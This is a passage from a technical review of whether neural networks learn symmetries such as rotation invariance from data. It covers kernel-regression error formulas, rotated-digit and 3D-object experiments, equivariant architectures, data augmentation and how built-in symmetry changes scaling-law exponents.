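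The absence of grokking is informative, but the conditions differed from those in modular arithmetic. The runs were probably long enough. Eight copies of 60,000 digits make almost half a million images, so at 500 images per step, 1,000 passes would take about a million steps, as many as in the original division experiment. But the digit networks already did well on new images at the angles they had trained on, so they had much less memorisation to replace with a general rule than a network that fails on nearly every held-out sum. Perin and Deny also list no weight decay among their training settings, and in Varma and colleagues' explanation, weight decay is what favours the general rule.

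### The error on one missing image

Perin and Deny explain the failure with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training is equivalent to kernel regression. Their simplest case has two classes, each with one original image turned to N angles. Class A images are labelled +1 and class B images −1. They arrange the 2N images in a ring so that the classes alternate, and assume that the similarity between two images depends only on how many places apart they are. In the table K of all these similarities, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place.

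The error on one missing image of class A follows in five steps:

1. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the ring, each with its own eigenvalue λ. The fastest wave alternates between +1 and −1, which is exactly the pattern of the correct labels. Call its eigenvalue λ_N.
2. Given every label but one, kernel regression fills the gap with the value that makes yᵀK⁻¹y smallest, where y is the list of all 2N values. This quantity is large for patterns that the kernel disfavours.
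3. Write the filled-in list as y − εδ, where y now holds the correct labels, δ is 1 at the missing image and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the error. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives ε = (δᵀK⁻¹y)/(δᵀK⁻¹δ).
4. Because y is the fastest wave, K⁻¹y = y/λ_N. The numerator is therefore 1/λ_N.
5. The denominator is one of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. The ring looks the same from every place, so these entries are all equal, and each is the average of 1/λ over all 2N eigenvalues.

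The result is

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average. The correct answer is 1 and the prediction is 1 − ε. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 means a prediction of zero, which favours neither class. Above 1 the sign flips, and the network chooses the wrong class.

An example with two images per class shows how this works. Let each image have similarity 1 to itself, b to the other image of its own class, and a to both images of the other class. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b for the constant pattern, 1 − b (twice), and 1 − 2a + b for the alternating pattern. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, they are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses are 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5, which average 1.99. The error is the inverse for the alternating pattern divided by this average, or 5/1.99 = 2.51.

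| Similarity to the other class (a) | Similarity within the class (b) | Error | Prediction (correct value is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51, wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05, barely right |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05, barely right |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54, right |

The missing image has two neighbours from the other class and only one from its own, so the answer is likely to be wrong. If b stays at 0.2, the answer is right only when a is below about 0.13.

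### Neighbours instead of symmetry

The complete set of class B images shows that rotating an image does not change its label. Kernel regression cannot apply this to class A, because training does not change the similarities between images. The B images affect the prediction only through their similarity to the missing image, which pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. If training could raise b to 1, the eigenvalue 1 − b would fall to zero, its inverse would become infinite and the error would vanish. A network with the symmetry built in starts with b = 1.

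A network without it can still succeed if the classes are far apart or if the training set contains turned copies close to the missing one. Perin and Deny illustrate both effects with two parallel circles of points, one for each class, and a similarity that falls with distance. As an example, take circles of radius 1 whose planes are 0.83 apart, and let the similarity be e^(−d²) for points at distance d. The formula then gives:

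| Points per class | Angle between neighbours in a class | Error on a missing point | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1.12 | wrong |
| 4 | 90° | 1.22 | wrong |
| 8 | 45° | 0.26 | right |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.0004 | right |

The error drops steeply within two doublings, even though the kernel never changes and the method learns nothing about rotation. A steep drop in error therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a symmetry. Accuracy on the digits rose gradually, probably because different images start being classified correctly at different numbers of angles.

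Real digits don't form such a tidy ring, because the rotated copies of a 3 are not evenly interleaved with those of a 7. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarities at each separation to impose this pattern, a step they admit nothing justifies in advance. The formula still closely matched exact kernel regression on pairs of digits at eight angles, for fully connected networks with one or five hidden layers, and roughly matched ordinary networks after training. The error was lower when the two sets of copies were further apart on average, and when the copies within each set were closer together.

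For all ten digits, they compared the theory with a trained network using only 13 original images per class, because exact kernel regression takes a lot of computation. The predicted and measured accuracies rose similarly as the number of angles grew.

The formula worked less well for a convolutional network that averages its activity over all positions before producing its output. This design guarantees invariance to shifts, not rotations, but the network's error on missing rotations was still remarkably low. Perin and Deny suspect that the network detects small patterns that remain when the image is rotated. When they made the filters non-overlapping, the network failed on some pairs of digits.

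If success depends on nearby examples, the number of examples needed grows quickly when several transformations combine. A network that needs 16 angles, 16 sizes and 16 positions of an object may need up to 4,096 versions of it. Perin and Deny suggest that this may be one reason vision networks need such large training sets. They also see the gradual improvement as consistent with scaling laws. However, they varied the spacing of the angles and tested on images from outside the training distribution, so the result is not a learning curve in the usual sense.

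### Where the infinite-width assumption may fail

Real networks have a finite width, and Perin and Deny cite evidence that the effective kernel of such networks changes quickly during the first few passes through the data. Feature learning could then, in principle, extend the rotation to a new class, which a fixed kernel cannot do. If treating rotated copies alike helps with the other nine digits, the network might build features that also make an upright 5 resemble a rotated one.

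The trained networks showed no sign of this, but they all started from the default random weights, whose size scales with width as in the kernel theory. In modular addition, starting from smaller weights made networks leave the kernel regime earlier. Perin and Deny accept that other starting weights, deeper networks or different datasets might let a network learn the symmetry. Repeating the digit experiment with small starting weights and weight decay would be a fairer test of feature learning.

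Nine complete digits also give a network few examples of what rotation does in general. If a network can learn this at all, adding more complete classes should help, even without new views of the incomplete class. The digit experiment always used nine complete classes, so it did not test this.

### More familiar objects

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 computer-modelled three-dimensional objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes. They varied the number of objects a network saw in every orientation from 10 to 40, and showed it the rest only in a narrow set of orientations, for example with the nose pointing down. Every object had 4,000 training images whatever the split. The networks included two convolutional designs, a transformer and a network modelled on the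 brain, and all reached 100% accuracy on new images of the object and orientation combinations they had trained on.

As the number of familiar objects increased, the networks got better at recognising the unfamiliar ones in new orientations. The improvement was mostly limited to orientations that look like a rotated photograph of a seen view. The networks also handled small changes of viewpoint fairly well, and some recognised an aeroplane from behind after seeing it only from the front, where the outline is similar. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance (2%).

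Cooper and colleagues turned these observations into a formula. Any change of orientation is a turn by some angle φ about some axis e. If c is the direction of the camera, they scored a new orientation by

closeness = 1 − φ/π

in-plane score = |c·e|

taking the highest value over all the orientations that the network had seen. The in-plane score is 1 when the axis points straight at the camera, so that the turn only rotates the picture. They combined these scores with matching ones for similar outlines. After fitting, the combined score had a correlation above 0.8 with the networks' measured accuracy across orientations in every main experiment. As the number of familiar objects grew, the in-plane score became a better predictor and closeness a worse one.

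Nearby examples can't easily explain this. Going from 10 to 40 familiar objects adds no new views of an unfamiliar aeroplane, but it does add competing aeroplanes in the test orientations. With a fixed kernel, that should make the task harder. This competition may also explain accuracies below chance, because if the only objects shown in an orientation during training were familiar ones, the network would tend to classify any object in that orientation as one of them.

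Training on more aeroplanes shown in every orientation even helped networks recognise unfamiliar block figures of the kind psychologists use to study mental rotation. The conclusion that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry from data is therefore too strong, at least for rotations in the plane of the picture.

To find the mechanism, Cooper and colleagues measured how steadily each unit near the network's output responds to an object. If its average response is r₁ in the seen orientations and r₂ in new ones, its invariance score is

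1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

so responses of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.86, while 0.8 and 0.1 score 0.22. They left out units that barely responded. Experiments with higher scores for familiar objects also had higher scores for unfamiliar ones, and higher scores for unfamiliar objects went with better recognition. Their explanation is that a unit learns to detect, say, a tail fin at many angles from the familiar aeroplanes, and then responds to the fins of unfamiliar ones too. The evidence is a correlation, since they did not remove the units to see whether recognition suffered.

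This piecemeal invariance spreads through shared parts and doesn't extend to rotation in depth. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because turning an object in depth hides some of its parts. It may also be unfair to expect more in some cases, because a few views of an unfamiliar object don't always show its far side, whereas a turned digit contains all the information in the upright one.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, had earlier found a related benefit from more varied training data. They arranged images in a grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint. In one dataset, these were six types of toy vehicle and six camera directions. They held out one cell in each row and column, then trained networks on increasing numbers of the other cells while keeping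 the total number of training images the same. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

Training on more combinations lowered accuracy on new images of those combinations, because each one had fewer examples, but substantially raised accuracy on the held-out combinations. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't determine how well a network generalises to new views. Madan and colleagues checked that the gain did not come only from training views being closer to the test views. But each extra combination shows a category from another side and also pairs that side with another category, so they could not use the grid to separate the two benefits, whereas Cooper and colleagues did separate them.

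Sharing layers between the two tasks slightly helped on familiar combinations, but two separate networks did much better on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that identifying a car model requires invariance to viewpoint, while identifying the viewpoint requires invariance to the model. Madan and colleagues measured each unit's specialisation as the geometric mean of its selectivity for one property and its invariance to the other, and networks with more specialised units did better on the unfamiliar combinations.

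### People and models with unusual poses

People recognise objects in odd positions much better than most of these networks do. In *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people computer-generated pictures of 51 kinds of object, without backgrounds. For each picture, they chose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers gave the same test to five networks trained only for vision and seven models that handle both images and text.

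| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
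| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of pictures exaggerates the gap somewhat. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another vision network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and they used its mistakes as the wrong answers. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, which is still far below people, who were nearly perfect.

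Very large training sets did not close the gap. The best of the five vision networks was trained on 3.6 billion pictures and scored 70.1% on the rotated objects. According to Ollikka and colleagues, an earlier survey of 37 networks by Abbas and Deny found that larger training sets generally helped. In that survey, networks trained on artificially rotated pictures coped well with rotation in the plane but still struggled with rotation in depth, as Cooper and colleagues also found.

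Gemini's scores are the exception, and they are hard for anyone outside Google to explain. The other language models in the test could also read the two names along with the picture and check which fit better, but they did worse, so that ability alone doesn't explain Gemini's scores. Gemini may have trained on more pictures or on more rotated objects. It may also have trained on the test objects themselves, since 3D models of them were available online. If so, its success would come from similar training examples and would be weak evidence that it had learned a general invariance. All seven models tested date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

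The experiment also can't show that people learned the invariance from experience. Perin and Deny point to a study in which newly hatched chicks recognised an artificial object from new viewpoints, which suggests that some of the ability may be inborn. Yet after a few days of practice, people can also adapt to unnatural transformations, such as seeing the world upside down through goggles.

Extra viewing time helps people but not the vision networks, which perform the same fixed computation on every picture. When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 milliseconds and then covered it with a flickering pattern, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the networks, but they made different mistakes. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time and err independently will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures. The networks agreed with one another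 well beyond chance, but much less with people. The networks seemed to rely on details, such as a stretcher's matchstick-like legs, while people relied more on overall shape.

### Learning the rotation as an operation

In classic experiments on mental rotation, the time people took to compare two objects grew in proportion to the angle between them, as if they were mentally turning one object until it matched the other. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) gave a network a similar procedure. They again used handwritten digits, but left out the 9s to avoid confusion with upside-down 6s. The training images were upright or turned by 36 or 72 degrees in either direction, and the test covered the full circle in steps of 36 degrees.

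Their network turns each image into a list of 70 numbers and learns an operation φ on that list that corresponds to a turn by one step. For an image turned by k steps, it applies the reverse operation k times, which should give the same list as for the upright digit. Training compares two turned copies of the same digit and minimises

classification loss + λ·‖Z₁ − Z₂‖²

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two lists after turning back, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A further term encourages φ to return to its starting point after a fixed number of steps. At test time the network does not know the angle. It tries every possible turn and keeps the one whose result best matches a stored set of upright representations.

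The network with the operation kept nearly the same accuracy at every angle, while an otherwise similar network without it lost accuracy sharply outside the trained angles. The method also worked for shifts. After training on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, the network recognised digits under most combinations of the two. By repeating a small step, the network can reach angles that never occurred in training, which a network that only compares new images with nearby examples cannot do.

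Dinh and Deny had to give the network information that ordinary training does not provide, including how far each training image had been turned. They also built in the idea of a repeating operation, though not the rule for rotating pixels. So far the method has worked only on simple images like these, and nobody has shown that it can recognise transformed objects outside the training range in large, complex datasets. Dinh and Deny say it is unclear how many layers a network would need before such an operation could represent rotation in depth.

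## Built-in symmetry and the slope of the learning curve

Dinh and Deny built part of a symmetry into their network. Designers can also build in the whole symmetry, so that the network respects it whatever its weights are. The learning curve of such a network shows how the error falls when the network doesn't have to learn the symmetry. An ordinary network on the same task usually starts with a higher error, and if it learns the symmetry from its examples, the two curves should meet.

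### A shift or a steeper slope

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated what an invariance is worth when the kernel respects it from the start. The error above the noise in the labels is proportional to

(σ²·V/n)^(2r/(2r + d))

σ² is the strength of the noise, and r measures how smooth the target function is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits, where all symmetric versions of an input count as one point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

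Building in a finite symmetry group with |G| members divides V by |G| and leaves d unchanged. Since only V/n matters, this has the same effect as having |G| times as many examples. On logarithmic axes, the curve moves left by log |G| and keeps its slope. The division table, with its group of 96 transformations, is a similar case.

A continuous group can also lower d. Three angles specify a rotation in three-dimensional space, so treating each orbit as one point can remove three dimensions from the data. The exponent then rises and the curve becomes steeper.

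The table compares the two effects for r = 2 and d = 6. Errors are relative to the error of a learner without the symmetry at n = 1,000. The continuous group is assumed to bring no gain at that size, to isolate the change in slope.

| Training examples | No symmetry | Group of 4 built in | Three-dimensional group built in | Group of 4 learned part-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
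| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.036 |

On logarithmic axes, the learning curves for the learner without the symmetry and the one with the group of 4 are parallel lines with a slope of −0.4. The learner with the three-dimensional group has a steeper slope of −0.57, so its advantage grows, reaching a factor of 3.3.

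The last column shows a learner that starts without the symmetry and acquires all of it between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Over that range, its error moves from its original curve to the curve of the learner with the built-in group, so it falls by 77% instead of the 60% expected without the symmetry. If the learner acquired all of the symmetry within one doubling of n, its error would fall by 56% over that doubling instead of 24%.

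Learning the symmetry divides the error by |G|^α on top of the usual decline, so the effect is hard to see when the group G or the exponent α is small. With four rotations and α = 0.1, learning it would lower the error by only 13%.

The gain is at most a factor of |G|. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that for kernels it grows with n and can approach |G| only when the training set is large. While the gain is growing, the gap between the learning curves with and without built-in symmetry widens, so even a finite group can make the measured slope steeper over a limited range of n.

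Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, derived a similar ceiling for classifiers in general, including convolutional networks. Their bound on the gap between training error and test error depends on how many small balls it takes to cover all possible inputs. Invariance to T transformations can divide that number by T and the bound by √T. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples, dividing it by √T has the same effect as training on T times as many examples. Invariance brings no gain if the transformations leave the inputs unchanged, as rotation does with a picture of a plain disc.

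### Force fields and colliding objects

The clearest difference in slope comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged (invariance) and rotates the forces with it (equivariance). They trained the networks on 34 million molecules, using each one once.

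The study compared four designs, all of which pass information between neighbouring atoms. One has no built-in rotational symmetry. The other three have it but represent geometry differently: EGNN uses vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses more detailed directional patterns.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks on simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. The networks had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. The study compared a standard transformer with one that has symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts built in. Both teams fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, but left out the constant term that sets a floor on the loss.

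| Study | Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Brehmer and colleagues | standard transformer | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
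| Brehmer and colleagues | equivariant transformer | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes 9.4 times as many molecules at an exponent of 0.31 and 2.5 times as many at 0.75.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that the loss of dimensions can't explain this difference. Their molecules have about 27 atoms on average, so the positions of the atoms have about 81 dimensions, and rotation accounts for three. If the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the manifold theory, removing three of 81 raises it by 4%. Real molecules probably vary along fewer than 81 dimensions, but removing three would raise the exponent from 0.31 to 0.75 only if there were about five to begin with.

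The three equivariant designs have the same rotational symmetry, but their exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75. Much of the difference must come from something else, such as how much geometric detail each design can represent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same trend within eSEN, whose exponent for computation rose when they let it represent more detailed patterns.

For the colliding objects, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard one at every computing budget over a thousandfold range. The two exponents for computation agree within their uncertainty, so the loss curve shifts down without changing slope. With the best split between model size and data, the exponent for computation is αβ/(α+β), where α is the exponent for model size and β is the exponent for data. The equivariant transformer has a higher β and a lower α, and these differences cancel in the exponent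 for computation.

Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a network needs few weights to represent free movement and gravity but many more to detect collisions precisely. They measured computation by counting operations, but the training times of two networks with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten.

Like those for language models, these exponents for data come from training for about one pass, so they also reflect the extra training steps that come with more data. Brehmer and colleagues separated the two effects in a second experiment by holding computation fixed and varying the amount of distinct data. The amount ranged from 200 billion tokens, each seen once, down to 2 million, each seen at least 100,000 times. A token here is one small face of an object's surface.

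The equivariant transformer's lead over the standard transformer shrank substantially as the data grew. We would expect this if the standard transformer were gradually learning the symmetry, but it may also just suffer more from repeated data. Brehmer and colleagues tried a scaling law for repeated data, but it did not fit these curves well, so there is no exponent to compare.

In the molecule study, the ordinary network fell further behind the one with built-in symmetry as the data grew. In the study of colliding objects, a gap remained even when every example was new. Either the ordinary networks never fully learned the symmetry, or other differences in design caused the gaps.

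### How the saving grows with the group

Adly (2026) tested the predicted factor of |G| in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* by changing the size of the group. The inputs are points in a ring, and the two labels alternate around it. Turning the ring by 1/m of a full circle leaves the pattern unchanged, so the group has m members, with m between 1 and 12. All the networks had 1,185 weights. The equivariant network applied the same small network to all m rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs.

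For each network and each m, Adly recorded the smallest training set on which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, trying sizes that doubled from 50 to 6,400 examples. The task itself gets harder as m grows, so Adly divided the number of examples an ordinary network needed by the number the equivariant network needed. Theory predicts that this ratio grows in proportion to m, which gives a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes.

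The measured slope was 1.28. With 12 rotations, the ordinary network needed 6,400 examples and the equivariant one 400. But the estimate is very uncertain:

| Measurement | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network, allowing for variation between group sizes only | 1.28 | 0.92 to 2.05 |
| Equivariant network, also allowing for variation between runs | 1.28 | −0.63 to 1.72 |
| Equivariant network, finer spacing of training-set sizes | −0.82 | −4.82 to 1.71 |
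| Network with the wrong symmetry | −0.77 | −1.93 to 1.48 |

In a repeat with new random starting weights, the equivariant network needed 1,600 examples for 12 rotations instead of 400. The slope in the repeat also depended on the target accuracy, falling from 0.96 for 70% to 0.14 for 85%. Adly calls the study exploratory and says the decision to analyse ratios came after a first look at the data.

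As a control, the network with the wrong symmetry also averaged over m rotated copies, but at 0.7 times the correct angles. If averaging helped only by limiting what a network can represent, this network should have gained too. The difference in slope between the right symmetry and the wrong one was 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, so the correct angles matter. Adly also concludes that a wrong symmetry is worse than none. The estimate of −0.77 is in that direction, but its interval includes zero.

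This experiment measures how far a symmetry shifts the learning curve at one level of accuracy, but not whether the slope changes.

### Augmentation

Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, is an alternative to building a symmetry into a network. Both methods require the same knowledge of the symmetry group, but augmentation does not guarantee that the trained network will have the symmetry.

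In the experiment with colliding objects, augmentation made no difference when every example was new. But when the networks went through a small training set thousands of times, augmentation made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a smaller benefit. When they trained on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes, the unconstrained network without augmentation eventually departed from its power law because it overfitted. With augmentation, it followed the same power law as on fresh data. Its exponent for computation stayed at 0.14, so eSEN's lead kept growing.

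They also added a term to the training loss that penalised wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly raised the exponent for data and lowered the one for model size. The exponent for computation did not change, and each example took six times as much computation.

Adly's augmented network did surprisingly badly, failing to reach 80% accuracy for nearly every group of three or more rotations, probably because its training loss was unusual. Ordinary augmentation scores the output for each rotated copy separately, whereas Adly averaged the outputs for all the copies and scored the average. The output for a single copy could therefore be wrong as long as the average was right, and the test used a single copy. When Adly also averaged over the copies at test time, the network became identical to the equivariant one.

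Augmentation can also do harm. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, point out that theories of the gain nearly always assume that every member of an orbit is equally likely to occur. They tested this assumption by training a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly rotated ones, which is impossible if all orientations are equally common. On several standard datasets of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes, the classifier often succeeded.

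If test objects always appear upright, a network gains little from learning how they look at other angles, and the expected factor of |G| can disappear. Lawrence and colleagues also proved, for a form of linear regression, that augmentation can raise the error even when the correct answer is invariant. This happens when an object's orientation is correlated with the answer, because augmentation removes that correlation.

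### Invariance without a threshold

Augmentation has a stronger effect on the average of many networks than on a single one. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that if infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and train on every transformed copy of every example, the average of their outputs is exactly equivariant, although the individual networks are not.

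The average prediction is invariant to turning a new picture by 90 degrees. The turned picture is as similar to each training example as the original picture is to that example turned back by 90 degrees. The turned-back copy is also in the training set, with the same label, so the weighted sum that gives the average prediction contains the same terms in a different order.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width, to continuous groups such as rotations, and to training on randomly transformed examples. Transforming an input has the same effect as changing the weights to match. If the random starting weights are as likely to take the changed values as the original ones, augmented training preserves this balance and the networks' average output stays equivariant. The design must not favour one direction, so a convolutional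 network with lopsided filter shapes doesn't meet the condition.

This invariance holds after any number of training steps and for any number of original examples, even one, so it doesn't depend on reaching a critical training-set size. It also holds for inputs unlike anything in the training set. In the infinitely wide case, it holds even before training, when the average output is zero for every input. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly invariant and still have a high error, and its invariance can't cause a sudden drop in error.

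Both results depend on augmenting the whole training set. Perin and Deny's experiment left out the upright copies of one digit, so neither result guarantees success there. Both results are also exact only for an average over infinitely many networks.

### Symmetries of the learning algorithm

Some learning curves become steeper as the amount of data grows. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, linked this to symmetries of the learning algorithm rather than of the function it learns.

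Suppose we mix the pixel values of every training and test picture by the same fixed rotation in the space of all pixel values. The pictures now look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights does exactly as well on them, on average, as on the originals. This is because a matching rotation of its first-layer weights cancels the mixing, and the rotated weights are as likely a starting point as the original ones. The learning algorithm is symmetric under this mixing, so it makes no use of how pixels are arranged. Xiao and Pennington call such a symmetry spurious because photographs don't have it.

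This differs from the invariance defined at the start, because mixing the pixels of only a single test picture generally changes the network's answer.

Designs that suit photographs have fewer spurious symmetries. A convolutional network performs just as well when the three colour values of every pixel are rotated in the same way. It does worse when each pixel gets its own random colour rotation, because a filter shared between positions can no longer detect the same pattern in different places. This scrambling doesn't affect networks with separate filters at every position, or infinitely wide convolutional networks that don't average over positions at the end.

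### Learning curves that steepen

Xiao and Pennington first measured the learning curve of a finite-width convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 320 to 45,000 images and then 90,000 with mirror images added. The network's final layer had separate weights for each position, so its design did not guarantee invariance to shifts. Up to about 10,000 images, its curve stayed close to that of the same network on colour-scrambled images, then became much steeper.

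The steepening disappeared when the colours were scrambled, when each position had its own filters, or when the network was replaced with its infinitely wide kernel version. The last result suggests that the steepening requires feature learning.

The network may have been learning to be nearly invariant to shifts, which its weights could achieve by averaging over positions in the final layer. Xiao and Pennington compared the network's predictions with those of a network that has this averaging built in. Versions that performed better had predictions closer to that network's and further from those of the infinitely wide one. But they varied the width and the amount of scrambling, not the number of examples, so their results don't show that the network became more invariant as its curve steepened.

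They used 12 training-set sizes on ImageNet, each about 1.4 times the one before. They trained a residual network (a deep convolutional design) and a small MLP-Mixer, which cuts a picture into patches and initially ignores the arrangement of pixels within each patch. They fitted one straight line to the results at the six smaller sizes and another to those at the six larger ones.

| Network and pictures | Shape of the learning curve | Exponent at larger sizes |
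|---|---|---|
| Residual network, normal pictures | nearly straight throughout | 0.41 |
| Residual network, colour-scrambled pictures | flatter, then steeper | 0.49 |
| MLP-Mixer, normal pictures | flatter, then steeper | 0.38 |

The paper's introduction gives the first exponent as 0.43. This exponent belongs to the network whose design already suits the data, and that network's curve does not steepen. The other curves steepen at around 200,000 pictures and end up with similar slopes. A floor in the error can't have caused the steepening.

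Xiao and Pennington suggest that overcoming a spurious symmetry takes at least about as many extra examples as the symmetry group has dimensions. Rotating three colour values takes three angles, and a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so the group for the scrambled pictures has 3 × 50,176 = 150,528 dimensions. The group for the MLP-Mixer's patches has 294,528. Both are close to 200,000.

The match is suggestive but rough. For CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, the same count gives 3,072, but the curve bends at around 10,000. The count also fails for a fixed shuffling of all the pixel values. Shuffles form a finite group, which has dimension zero, yet the residual networks stayed below 35% accuracy on shuffled pictures. They did equally badly on their training pictures, so they were failing to fit the data.

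### Whether the bend is a gradual transition

The bend has some of the features one would expect from a network that learns the structure of its task partway. It depends on feature learning and appears only when the algorithm starts with a symmetry that the pictures lack. After the bend, more data improves a network with a poorly matched design about as fast as one with a well-matched design.

But the error does not drop suddenly. At an exponent of 0.49, doubling the data reduces the error to 71% of its previous value, and this slope continues over the remaining sixfold range of sizes. The curve for the network on scrambled pictures does not meet the curve for normal pictures either. With slopes of 0.49 and 0.41, the ratio between the two errors shrinks by only about 13% over that range.

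Scrambling reduced accuracy less in larger models. On the full training set, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points in the smallest residual network and about 6 in the largest. In another family, EfficientNet, the drop shrank from about 4 points to about 1 as model size increased. These comparisons vary model size rather than the amount of training data, so they don't show where a learning curve would bend.

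A flat start followed by a steeper decline also has a simpler explanation. The learning curves for photographs in the 2017 survey had the same shape, as guessing gave way to learning, and scrambling the colours may just make the task harder and extend the flat part. The residual network's straight curve on normal pictures is consistent with either explanation.

The bend is best described as a crossover until someone shows that it sharpens as the problem grows. Changing the image resolution would be a natural way to vary the problem's size. If the dimension count is right, halving the width and height of the images should move the bend from about 200,000 examples to about 50,000. If the bend is a true transition, it should also become more gradual at the lower resolution. Even a true transition would mean that the network had overcome a mismatch between its algorithm and the data, not that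 it had learned that a rotated object keeps its label.

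## What a missing transition says about learned invariances

A smooth learning curve might seem to show that a network never learned the invariances of its task. The argument runs:

1. A network that has acquired an exact invariance gives the same output for every member of an orbit. Once it gets one member right, it gets them all right, so its error on the unseen members collapses at once.
2. The collapse shows up as a sudden drop in the learning curve.
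3. The measured learning curve has no sudden drop.
4. Therefore the network has not acquired the invariance.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. Results on small artificial tasks give the argument some support, since Hwang and Park found that networks learned the symmetries of addition at about the time they generalised.

### Unseen members and unseen orbits

Exact invariance guarantees a right answer only on orbits where the network already gets at least one entry right, so the size of the collapse depends on how many test examples lie on such orbits. In the division table, with 96 entries per orbit, a random half of the table almost certainly includes entries from every orbit, so the collapse would be complete. Swapping x and y in an addition table gives orbits of two entries. If the training set is a random 40% of the table, about 40% of the held-out entries have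 their mirror image in the training set. A network that had only memorised its training entries and was invariant to the swap would still fail on the other 60%.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argues that the share of these small orbits with at least one training entry matters more than the number of entries. In its experiments with random training sets, networks did not fully grok at a share of 64% but did at 70%.

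Photographs are much further from the ideal case. A new picture of a dog usually lies on an orbit with no training example, so invariance to quarter turns doesn't supply its label. At best, the invariance makes each training picture as useful as four, which lowers the error by 34% at a scaling exponent of 0.3.

One could defend the argument by testing on unseen members of familiar orbits. Perin and Deny did this with rotated digits, and the inference works there, since accuracy on the missing angles never jumped and the networks had not learned the rotation. But that experiment tests the invariance directly, so it does not rely on the shape of an ordinary learning curve.

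### Invariances learned without a jump

A built-in invariance causes no drop because the network has it from the start. The defender can fairly exclude networks with built-in invariances, though it is not always clear which networks these are. For example, the hidden layers of EScAIP, a network that predicts the forces on atoms, are exactly invariant to rotation by design, but its output layer can still break the symmetry.

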